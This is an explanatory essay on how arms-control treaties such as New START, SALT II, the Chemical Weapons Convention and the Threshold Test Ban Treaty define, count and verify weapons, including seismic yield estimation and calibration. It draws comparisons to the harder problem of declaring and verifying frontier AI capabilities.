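# How verification regimes define and exchange data on weapons and AI capabilities

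## What a verification regime needs before anyone can inspect

A verification regime is the part of an agreement that lets each party check whether the others are complying. In arms control, it usually combines written definitions, data exchanges, inspection rights and a forum for disagreements. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, built such regimes for their nuclear missiles from the 1970s onwards. More recently, governments and researchers have asked whether similar arrangements could cover artificial intelligence (AI). Limits or reporting duties might apply to the amount of computing used to build a system, or to what the finished system can do.

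Suppose two states agree to keep no more than 1,550 nuclear warheads each on their long-range missiles and bombers. Neither can yet tell whether the other complies. The agreement has to say how many warheads each bomber counts as, since a bomber may have room for sixteen weapons and carry none today. Each state has to disclose where its missiles are, or nobody can tell whether a missile photographed by satellite on a transporter is a known one or an extra. The two also need somewhere to raise questions about new weapons, because one side will eventually build something that fits none of the agreed descriptions. Inspectors can't make up for these things if they are missing. Without an agreed list, an inspector who reaches a base can count objects but has nothing to compare the count with.

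The figure of 1,550 comes from New START, which the United States and Russia signed on 8 April 2010 and which entered into force on 5 February 2011. The treaty text, which the U.S. Department of State published as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), set three ceilings for each side:

- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, where the missiles are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and their submarine-launched counterparts (SLBMs), and "deployed" means, for a missile, sitting in a working launcher;
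- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

Negotiators added the ceiling of 800 during the talks. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the ceiling was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill if it broke out of the treaty.

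Both countries announced that they had met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. It promised to stay within the limits but stopped accepting inspections and sending data, so the United States could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer.

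Nothing has replaced it. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (December 2026) noted that no negotiations were under way with either Russia or China. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China had met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

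### From a promise to a dispute, in five steps

New START's articles form a chain: obligation, definition, declaration, checking, consultation. Each step produces something that the next one cannot do without.

The obligation is the promise itself, here to stay at or below 1,550 deployed warheads. The parties need definitions and counting rules so that two officials from opposite sides who look at the same bomber arrive at the same figure. (New START counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry.) Each party can then make a declaration of what it has, of which type, and where. A declaration breaks up a question that outsiders can't answer directly, such as how many warheads Russia has deployed, into smaller ones they can check, such as whether a particular missile at a particular base carries the declared number of warheads.

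The parties then check the list against what they find by satellite and inspection. Most of it matches. When they find a mismatch, or an object that nobody had thought of, they consult. New START set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission for this, a standing body of the two governments that was due to meet at least twice a year. The commission could also agree on changes to the treaty's technical protocol, provided they did not affect the parties' substantive rights and obligations. A dispute about an unusual case could therefore lead to a better rule, and the process could start again from that rule.

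The Moscow Treaty of 2002, New START's predecessor, lacked the second link. It committed each side to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012 but did not define which warheads counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that each government therefore declared whatever number it chose to count, and the other had no means of confirming it. The 1991 START treaty was still in force for most of those years, and its inspections and data exchanges gave each side a detailed picture of the other's forces. But neither side could use this information to judge the other's compliance, because they had never agreed which warheads the Moscow Treaty limited.

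Donald Rumsfeld, the Bush administration's Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the treaty needed no detailed verification because it only recorded reductions that both countries intended to make anyway. That argument is fair as long as the intentions last, but it also means the treaty could not reassure a government that had begun to doubt them.

In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) treat the language of a treaty as the core of its verification regime. They trace many compliance concerns in the early US–Soviet agreements to vague or ambiguous wording. They also cite Paul Nitze, a negotiator in the Reagan administration, who endorsed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly for its inspections and partly for the clarity of its text.

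### Monitoring, verification and the words that go with them

Arms controllers distinguish between "monitoring" and "verification", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. *Monitoring* is collecting information about a party's activities, for example by photographing a missile base from orbit. *Verification* is judging from that information and the party's declarations whether it is keeping the agreement, as when a government concludes from photographs and lists that the other side has fewer than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places this judgment at the political level.

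No independent body judges compliance with the US–Russian treaties. Podvig and Woolf point out that each government analyses the data and reaches its own verdict, and that the commissions exist so the two can compare their conclusions and find compromises. Reaching a verdict can be hard even in good faith, because images can be ambiguous, sources can conflict, and the treaty's wording sometimes doesn't clearly cover the activity an image shows.

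A government must decide how sure it needs to be that the other side is complying. In the 1970s the American test was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Reagan officials thought this too lax, because a rival that broke small rules at will would do political damage even if it gained no military advantage. They asked for "effective" verification that would also catch lesser violations. The Congressional Research Service judged that the two standards were much alike in practice. Nitze said verification of the 1987 treaty would give "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

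Most of the monitoring comes from *national technical means*, a state's own collection systems, which it operates without the other side's help, such as an American reconnaissance satellite passing over Russian missile silos. States would run these systems even without a treaty, but a treaty can protect them. New START barred each party from blinding or jamming the other's satellites and from using concealment that impeded verification, though it allowed environmental shelters and ordinary cover at missile bases.

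The path of one Russian missile illustrates the remaining terms. Under New START, Russia had to send the United States a *notification*, a message in an agreed format that reports an event or a change, 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk. The Americans could then watch for the move by satellite. If crews later took the missile out of its launcher for maintenance, both missile and launcher became non-deployed, and Russia had five days to report that as well. Each notification updated the *declared data*, the information that a party formally gives under an agreement and that others may check, which included the number of warheads on that missile. The updates built on a *baseline*, the first full set of declared data, which each side had to provide within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force. The United States needed this baseline to work out Russia's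 total number of missiles from the notifications.

Nuclear inspectors assess a declaration for *correctness* and *completeness*. Correctness means that what a party declared is true. If the declaration lists four warheads for a missile, for example, inspectors find four. Completeness means that the party declared everything it should have, so there is no unlisted missile stored in a shed somewhere. Correctness is much easier to check because the declaration lists the places to inspect.

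In the 1980s, American planners did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before START, and feared that any count would be incomplete because some would stay hidden. New START allowed up to eight inspections a year, in which inspectors could look for undeclared items as well as confirm declared ones, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the treaty. They could inspect only sites that a party had declared, currently or in the past. The treaty also confined non-deployed missiles to listed kinds of facility and allowed them no more than 30 days in transit between sites. A missile found anywhere else was therefore evidence of a violation by itself, even without a full count of the others.

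It also helped that by 2011 the United States had been counting Russian missiles for 15 years. The Congressional Research Service reasoned that any missiles still hidden from before START would be ageing and probably short of maintenance. This reasoning depends on missiles deteriorating physically, so it does not apply to everything a state might want to limit.

### Why an AI capability is harder to declare than a missile

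A *frontier AI developer* is an organisation, usually a company, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adopts a definition of "frontier AI" that covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones across many tasks. Such a model is a very large file of numbers. Developers produce it by *training*, in which computers process huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model performs well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Board puts the growth of training compute at roughly a doubling every six months over a decade. Those twenty doublings amount to about a millionfold increase.

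Like missiles, the chips that provide computing power are physical objects that can be counted. Large-scale training needs a great many of them, often together in data centres that are hard to hide, and about 90% of the most advanced chips come from a single manufacturer, TSMC. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore considers computing power one of the most promising places to start, and some AI rules already use an amount of training compute as their threshold. Developers can get round compute-based oversight, for example by renting data-centre capacity in another country. Compute also measures the resources used to train a model rather than its capabilities, which are what most people worry about.

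A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do under stated conditions. Suppose a developer gives a model fifty programs, each with a hidden security flaw, and the model finds ten of the flaws. A month later, the developer lets the same model, with its weights unchanged, run the programs, retry after failures and work ten times as long, and it finds thirty. It is unclear which result belongs in the declaration. Unlike the number of warheads on a missile, the score depends on *elicitation*, the prompts, tools, further training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Finding a flaw shows that the model can find it, unless the answer had leaked into its training data, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

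A verifier also cannot rely on examining a model's inner workings instead of testing it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that the techniques for understanding those workings are not yet good enough to provide reliable verification for another party. Many properties of these models are difficult to verify directly even for their developers. The Board is more hopeful about confirming that a developer followed an agreed testing procedure. That would be useful, but it would establish only that the test took place as described, not whether it was good enough to find what the model can do.

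A regime also has to keep track of changes. New START could require 48 hours' notice because a missile has to leave its factory and others can see it leave. In the example, engineers changed some software around the model before the second test, and the recorded capability rose from ten flaws to thirty without any delivery or construction that a satellite could detect. A rule requiring notice of such changes would first have to specify what counts as one: a new tool, a longer time limit, another round of training, or only a higher score on an agreed test.

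Arms control has faced a milder version of this difficulty, since observers also infer a missile's range from tests, and the parties to the 1987 treaty disagreed over this. For AI, the difficulty affects every step of verification. A definition would have to specify the test and the elicitation method as well as the ability. A declared score would mean little without the conditions that produced it. To check the score, an outsider would need access to the same model and assurance that the company was not running a more capable one undeclared. The parties would still need a forum to dispute whether the test was fair.

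## How treaties turn a weapon into something both sides can count

Missiles are far easier to define than AI capabilities, yet the negotiators of New START still needed ninety numbered definitions. They did not define "strategic offensive arms", even though those were what the treaty limited. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the parties instead listed the missiles, launchers and bombers they meant and defined each of those broadly enough to cover modernised replacements.

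### What the ninety terms do

Some of the definitions set which weapons were covered. An ICBM was a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 km, the shortest distance from Russia's northwestern edge to the northeastern corner of the US mainland. For submarine missiles the threshold was 600 km, which excluded tactical naval weapons. A bomber counted as a "heavy bomber" if any aircraft of its type had a range of more than 8,000 km or was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The equipment test covered aircraft that couldn't fly far enough themselves but could launch a missile that would fly the rest of the way.

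The parties then had to define range, because it depends on how heavily an aircraft is loaded and how it is flown. They defined it as the distance an aircraft can fly without refuelling if it starts with full tanks and 7,500 kg of weapons, follows the most economical flight profile, and lands with no more than 5% of its fuel left.

Other terms define an object's status. A new missile type stayed a "prototype", outside the central limits, until its owner had launched more than twenty or deployed a launcher for it, so a government could cancel a programme before its missiles counted toward those limits. A new silo came under the treaty when builders first installed and closed its door. Under the 1991 START treaty, this happened earlier, when workers finished pouring the concrete or twelve months after they started digging. Each of these events has a date, and silo construction happens in the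 open.

Much of the list concerns places and procedures, and some of it looks trivial. "Each year" meant twelve months from the treaty's anniversary, because the inspection quotas ran on that calendar. Any plant that met the definition of a production facility had to appear in the database, whatever its owner called it. A site counted as a repair facility only if its owner declared it as one, but a party gained little by not declaring it, since it could not keep treaty-limited items at an undeclared site.

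The most important term is probably "warhead", which New START defined as "a unit of account, not a physical item". The physical item is the *reentry vehicle*, the part of a missile's front end that carries the weapon down through the atmosphere. Each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, even if it held conventional explosive. The only exception was for missiles on which the owner declared at least one nuclear reentry vehicle, where decoys, ballast and other non-nuclear objects did not count. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that these objects were not nuclear.

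The same bookkeeping applied to whole missiles. American missiles travel in pieces, so the first stage alone counted as the missile. Some Russian missiles travel in sealed launch canisters, which counted as full from the day they first left the plant where they were loaded until the missile was fired or removed for elimination. Neither side had to open a canister to know how to record it in the database.

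A last group of terms settles whether two objects are the same thing. A missile was a "new type" if it differed from every declared type in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages;
- the propellant of any stage;
- the length of the first stage, or of the assembled missile without its front section, by more than 3%;
- the diameter of the first stage, by more than 3%.

The 3% threshold for a new type came from the tolerance for inspectors' measurements. A missile passed as declared if its measured dimensions were within 3% of the declared ones. If the declared length were 20 metres, an inspector would accept anything from 19.4 to 20.6 metres. If the parties had set the new-type threshold at 1%, a missile of 20.4 metres would legally have been a new type, but the inspector would have confirmed it as the old one. By using the same figure for both, the negotiators ensured that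 inspections could establish any difference the treaty recognised.

However, the definition is based on size and construction rather than performance, so an engineer could make a missile much more accurate without adding 60 centimetres. The unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 used a different list of characteristics, with a margin of 5%. Besides dimensions, stages and propellant, the *SALT II Text* (1979) covers launch-weight and *throw-weight*, which is roughly the weight of the warheads, decoys and dispensing gear that a missile carries. These two weights are a closer guide to what a missile can do, but nobody can check them by measuring its dimensions.

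### Attributed warheads and loaded warheads

Satellite images show missile silos, but not how many reentry vehicles sit under a missile's nose cone. The START negotiators worked around this limit with *attribution*, a rule that counted every missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads, regardless of how many were on board. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes how each party counted the other's launchers, assumed that each held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads listed in an agreed database. For most missiles, that number was the most reentry vehicles the type had carried in a test. Inspectors opened a nose cone only to confirm that it held no more than the attributed number.

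For missiles, New START dropped attribution, which assigned every missile of a type the same number of warheads, and instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. That count could differ from one missile to the next and change over the treaty's life.

A hypothetical American force has ten missiles and five bombers. START attributes ten reentry vehicles to each missile because that type has flown with ten, but the Air Force has loaded only three on each. Each bomber is equipped to carry up to twenty long-range nuclear cruise missiles but has none loaded.

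| | On board today | START count | New START count | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten missiles | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Five bombers | 0 | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 30 | 150 | 35 | 200 |

The START figure of 150 is well above what the force carries today and closer to what it could carry after some weeks of loading. The New START figure of 35 is close to today's load but gives little indication of how much the force could carry. Which figure is better depends on whether a government worries more about the forces it faces now or about a rival quietly filling its empty spaces.

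The two methods also require different verification. Attribution needs a count of launchers and occasional spot checks. Counting real loads needs a declaration for each missile and regular access to test it. At the start of a New START inspection, the hosts listed the number of warheads on each missile at the base, and the visitors then picked one missile to examine. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. As a result, the United States could not check those numbers on site for almost six years before the treaty expired. An attributed total would have been easier to keep checking, because satellites can count silos without anyone's permission.

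A government could exploit attribution by testing a new missile with few reentry vehicles, getting a low count, and adding more later. The US State Department's *START Treaty* contains two rules against this. If a missile in a test performed the manoeuvre for releasing a reentry vehicle without releasing one, the manoeuvre counted as a reentry vehicle. Most new types also had a minimum count, which was 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kg and reentry vehicles of 150 kg would count as at least five warheads (800 ÷ 150 ≈ 5.3), even if its owner had only ever tested it with three.

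This mechanical rule produced odd results under START, which treated almost every launcher as holding a missile until its owner destroyed the launcher by an approved method. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists some of them. Silos that the United States had emptied of Peacekeeper missiles still counted as deployed. So did 96 launch tubes on four converted Navy submarines, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles. In some storage bunkers, one missile counted as deployed and the missile next to it did not. New START avoided these results by counting a launcher as deployed only if it contained a missile.

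New START still assigned bombers a fixed number of warheads, one for each aircraft. START had counted ten for most American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles and eight for most Soviet ones, about half of what they could carry, and one for other nuclear bombers. The parties could not count real loads as they did for missiles, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. Every bomber would have counted as zero, even if its weapons were in a bunker nearby. The Congressional Research Service calls the figure of one arbitrary, while the US government defends it in its analysis as a compromise between an empty aircraft and a capable one. The government also argues that bombers are too slow to be good weapons for a surprise first strike, which gave both sides a reason to count them leniently.

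Counting each bomber as one warhead distorted the totals. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists calculated from the first published data that 144 of the 1,800 deployed warheads the United States reported were bombers counted at one each. Fewer than half of those aircraft had a nuclear mission; the rest counted because they still had some nuclear equipment installed. Up to 300 actual bomber weapons at the bases were not counted. Russia's total of 1,537 included 76 warheads attributed to bombers under the same rule.

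New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* had already warned that the new treaty might not reduce deployed warheads, and pointed out that its ceiling of 1,550 was only 8.8% below 1,700, the lower end of the Moscow Treaty's range. The doubt was reasonable because the United States had included weapons stored near its bombers in its Moscow Treaty total, so a change in the counting rule could lower the official number without moving any weapons. By Kristensen's figures, the effect for the United States was about 150 weapons, which is small compared with 1,800 but as large as the gap between 1,700 and 1,550.

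### Differences that a satellite can see

SALT II, unlike START and New START, did not provide for inspectors, so each side had to be able to apply its definitions using satellites. This was difficult for aircraft, because the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter, and the treaty was meant to count only the bombers.

The negotiators answered with a rule based on "functionally related observable differences". An aircraft that looked like a heavy bomber counted as one unless it had visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job, and the other side had to be able to verify those features by national technical means. A missing bomb bay would qualify, but a different paint scheme would not, because paint is visible but does not affect whether the aircraft can drop bombs.

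The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a heavy bomber type, as tankers. The *SALT II Text* would have required it to alter all 31 within six months of the treaty's entry into force so that a satellite could tell them from bombers. The negotiators did not apply this standard everywhere. For existing bomber types, any external difference was enough to distinguish aircraft with long-range cruise missiles from those without. The Tupolev-142 was a submarine hunter closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, and the parties simply agreed that these aircraft "in their current configuration" were a different type.

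Under SALT II, if a launcher had ever fired a missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type with no visible difference counted as a launcher of such missiles, except those for testing and training. A government that wanted a lower count therefore had to build launchers that looked different. The parties also agreed to count all ICBM launchers in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as launchers of these missiles.

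START and New START replaced the SALT II phrase with "distinguishable", which shifted some of the verification from satellites to inspectors. Two items were distinguishable if the sum of their functional and external differences was observable by national technical means or, where the other side found this inconclusive, visible during an inspection. Under START, the owner chose the distinguishing features. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the owner did not have to make these features visible from space or park an aircraft where a satellite could photograph it. The features had to be meaningful, however, and a party that found them unconvincing could take the matter to the treaty's commission.

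This allowed the United States to remove some of its B-52s from the count by altering them so that they no longer carried nuclear weapons, while other B-52s still counted. Without an agreed way to tell the two apart, Russia would have had good reason to insist on counting them all.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The definitions so far identify a weapon by its properties, regardless of what its owner intends. That approach fails for chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water and armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

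The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities held are consistent with that purpose. Inspectors can check the types and quantities. For example, a laboratory that tests gas masks could justify holding a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes.

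Even so, inspectors could not examine the purpose of every chemical in every factory, so the convention adds three lists, called schedules, of chemicals for governments and inspectors to check first. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may keep no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. A state must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of it in a year. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, and a state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one in a year. Inspectors can compare the declared amounts with a plant's records and equipment.

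The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the schedules. Chlorine is unlisted, for example, but using it as a weapon is still a violation. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules in 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury, but the purpose test already made them illegal as weapons. The member states added them to Schedule 1 the following year, which made them subject to the declaration duties and the one-tonne cap.

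The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a purpose test but no schedules. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes. The parties never agreed on a list of agents or on any amounts, so someone who found a flask of anthrax in a vaccine laboratory would have no figure to compare it with. The convention also has no inspectorate. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

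Lists would probably have helped less with biological weapons than they do with chemical ones. A laboratory can grow a permitted sample of bacteria into a large stock within days, so a cap on quantity gives little warning. When a treaty judges an agent only by its purpose, clear evidence of a violation tends to arrive late, for example when someone finds the agent inside a munition.

A purpose test would be useless for counting missiles. The United States and Russia both openly intend their missiles for nuclear war, and they were negotiating how many each could have. A ban can rest on purpose because a single proven case breaks it, but a ceiling of 1,550 needs a unit that both sides can count. The New START negotiators did make limited use of purpose. They exempted missiles developed and tested *solely* to intercept objects above the Earth's surface, a stated purpose that a government could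 compare with the missile's test record.

### Weapons just outside the definition

The more precise a definition is, the better engineers know which features to avoid to keep a weapon from being counted. A nuclear-armed torpedo that can cross an ocean, such as Russia's Poseidon, is neither a ballistic missile nor an airplane, so it would not have counted toward any New START total, no matter how many a country built.

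Negotiators created some of the gaps themselves. The definition of an air-launched cruise missile covered only types that a party had tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986. American negotiators picked the date to leave out the Tomahawk, a naval missile that the United States had once tested from an aircraft. START banned ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, but an agreed statement excluded anything that used aerodynamic lift for any part of its flight. The ban therefore did not cover a glider released from a rocket under a bomber's wing.

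The START negotiators tried to close such gaps by naming weapons that neither side yet had. Besides air-launched ballistic missiles, they banned long-range ballistic missiles on surface ships, launchers on the seabed and systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit. They also required each side to notify the other of "new kinds" of strategic arms. A list of banned weapons is easy to check, since one example proves a violation, but it covers only the weapons its drafters thought of.

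New START's Article V replaced the list with a distinction between new types and new kinds of weapons. A new *type* was a missile or bomber that met the existing definitions and so counted automatically. A new *kind* was a strategic weapon that did not meet them, and if a party believed the other was developing one, it had the right to raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

This was a weak response to the problem. The commission could already discuss anything that either side put on its agenda, and according to the US government's own analysis, the clause was there "only for emphasis". A party that deployed a disputed weapon had to try to resolve the question, but it could deploy the weapon first. To leave room for its own designs, the United States had also narrowed the clause during the talks by stating that it would not regard future non-nuclear weapons of strategic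 range as new kinds if they fell outside the treaty's other definitions.

Looser wording might not have worked better. SALT II's definition of a heavy bomber covered any future type that could do the job "in a manner similar or superior to" existing ones. That is hard to design around, but the two governments still had to agree in their commission on what counted as similar. A broad definition at least presumes that a new weapon is covered, so its owner has to argue that it isn't, whereas New START's clause left the other side to argue that it was, and the owner could keep building during the talks.

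In 2019, Trump administration officials told the Senate that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic weapons that would not count under New START. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts wanted to refuse to extend the treaty unless Russia agreed to count these weapons, while others wanted to extend it first and negotiate afterwards because most of the weapons would not enter service until the late 2020s. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without changing its definitions, and it expired in 2026 without an agreement to widen them.

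## When the limit depends on a measurement

An inspector can check the length of a missile with a tape measure, so the New START parties only had to agree on a tolerance of 3%. Some treaties limit quantities that inspectors can't measure as directly, such as the energy of a bomb that explodes deep underground or the plutonium in the pipes of a chemical plant. The parties then have to agree on how to infer the quantity from something else, and on how large an error to accept before a high reading counts as a violation.

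The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground weapon tests with a *yield*, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer after the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Negotiators thought that seismic stations outside the testing country could monitor any of these limits.

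### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, much as an earthquake does. The first to reach a distant station are P waves, which are pressure waves that travel through the planet's interior. A seismologist measures the height of the wave on the recording (A) and the duration of one cycle (T), and calculates a magnitude:

m = log10(A/T) + C

C corrects for the distance the wave has travelled. Analysts average the results from many stations, then convert the magnitude into a yield Y in kilotons with a second formula:

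m = a + b log10(Y)

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and they differ from one test site to another. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these published values for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and the main American one in Nevada:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y)

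The difference comes from the rock deep below the sites. Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the upper mantle is unusually hot and may be partly molten, and this rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so the waves pass through it with little loss.

A test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk therefore has a magnitude of about 6.08, while the same explosion in Nevada would produce only 5.68. If an American analyst applies Nevada's constants to the Soviet signal, (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, and 10 to the power of 2.67 gives a yield of about 470 kilotons, so a legal test appears to be more than three times the limit.

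American officials had good evidence of this effect long before the treaty. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island with colder rock beneath it. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for the explosion.

An even earlier hint came in 1960, when Soviet negotiators said that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground in Kyrgyzstan, had produced the same seismic signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter reasonably rejected the statement because it came with no supporting details for him to check. Khalturin and colleagues find the statement understandable given what seismologists now know about the two regions.

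### The accusations against the Soviet Union

The US government corrected for the difference between the sites by subtracting a fixed amount from the magnitude of each Soviet test. The dispute was over how much to subtract. An error of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third. In the example above, the right correction is 0.40, and a correction of 0.30 would still make the legal test look like one of 200 kilotons.

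Government-sponsored panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times. In March 1987 the Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress that some Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. It could point to several tests with much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The biggest explosions at the Kazakh site had also grown markedly about two years after the signing, which some took to mean that the Soviet Union had first kept to the limit and then broken it.

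The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found this evidence weak. Depending on the correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above that level. With a correction of 0.35, the estimated yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged almost exactly 150 kilotons. The growth in yields could also be innocent, since the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site. The Soviet Union had also offered to let Americans calibrate its test site, which would have been unwise if it had cheated, because better constants would expose past violations too.

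Evernden and Marsh (1987), a geophysicist and a defence analyst, likewise traced mistaken claims of Soviet cheating to the difference between the sites. Van der Vink and Paine also argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainties to delay it. Paine was hardly neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic stations near the test sites. But the case against the accusation of cheating doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because the estimated yields follow the pattern one would expect from a country that tested up to the limit and stopped there.

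### Random error and bias

Even with the right constants, repeated measurements of the same yield would scatter, because instruments differ and small variations in the rock focus or weaken the waves. This scatter is *random error*, which pushes some readings up and others down. Using Nevada's constants for Kazakhstan causes *bias*, or systematic error, which pushes all the readings in the same direction.

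Seismologists commonly put the uncertainty in yield estimates for Soviet tests at a "factor of two", meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The Defense Department told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have had a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading. If the error is random, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the chance of this happening three times in a row is about one in 64,000. A country that cheats also can't tell in advance whether the error will raise or lower the estimate, and its first test might be measured at 450.

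Random error leaves some room for small violations. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will read above the limit, so a government can't treat every reading above 150 as a breach. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it would take a reading of about 180 to 190 to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. Bomb designers can also miss their intended yield. The two governments therefore agreed to what people involved called the "whoops" clause, under which one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

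More data reduces random error. If each method has an independent uncertainty of a factor of two, combining n methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 2^(1/√n), about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Seismologists could do this by measuring surface waves as well as P waves.

None of this removes bias. If the correction makes every Soviet test look a third too large, 200 tests will give a precise estimate that is still a third too large. Repeating an AI test likewise won't correct the result if the testers never bring out the model's full ability. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, because a government that discovers the bias can exceed the limit by a predictable amount every time. The remedy is *calibration*, which means measuring something whose true value is known and correcting the method until it gives that value.

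### Calibrating the test sites

The treaty's original protocol required each side to test only at designated sites, describe their geology, and supply the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area. According to a White House account in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, these could be past tests or new ones. The other side could then compare the yields with its own seismic records and work out the constants for each area.

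However, the exchange was due only once both countries had ratified the treaty. The Senate delayed ratification partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately, so the United States did not receive the data that would have improved its measurements. According to van der Vink and Paine, the two countries exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

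The protocol also gave neither side a way to confirm the yields the other reported. Suppose the Soviet Union had reported two 150-kiloton calibration tests as 100 kilotons. The Americans would have set their constants from those figures, and a later 225-kiloton test would have looked like a legal 150-kiloton one. Calibration is useful only if both sides trust the reported yields, so somebody had to measure them independently at the site.

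In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try this in a Joint Verification Experiment. Each would explode one nuclear device at its own test site while the other side's scientists measured the explosion. The tests took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole next to the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock, crushing the cable and short-circuiting it further and further along its length. Equipment at the surface measures how quickly the working part of the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. As the physicist Frederick Lamb explains, a larger explosion produces a faster initial shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. Because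 the cable records the shock close to the bomb, the hot mantle under Nevada doesn't affect the measurement.

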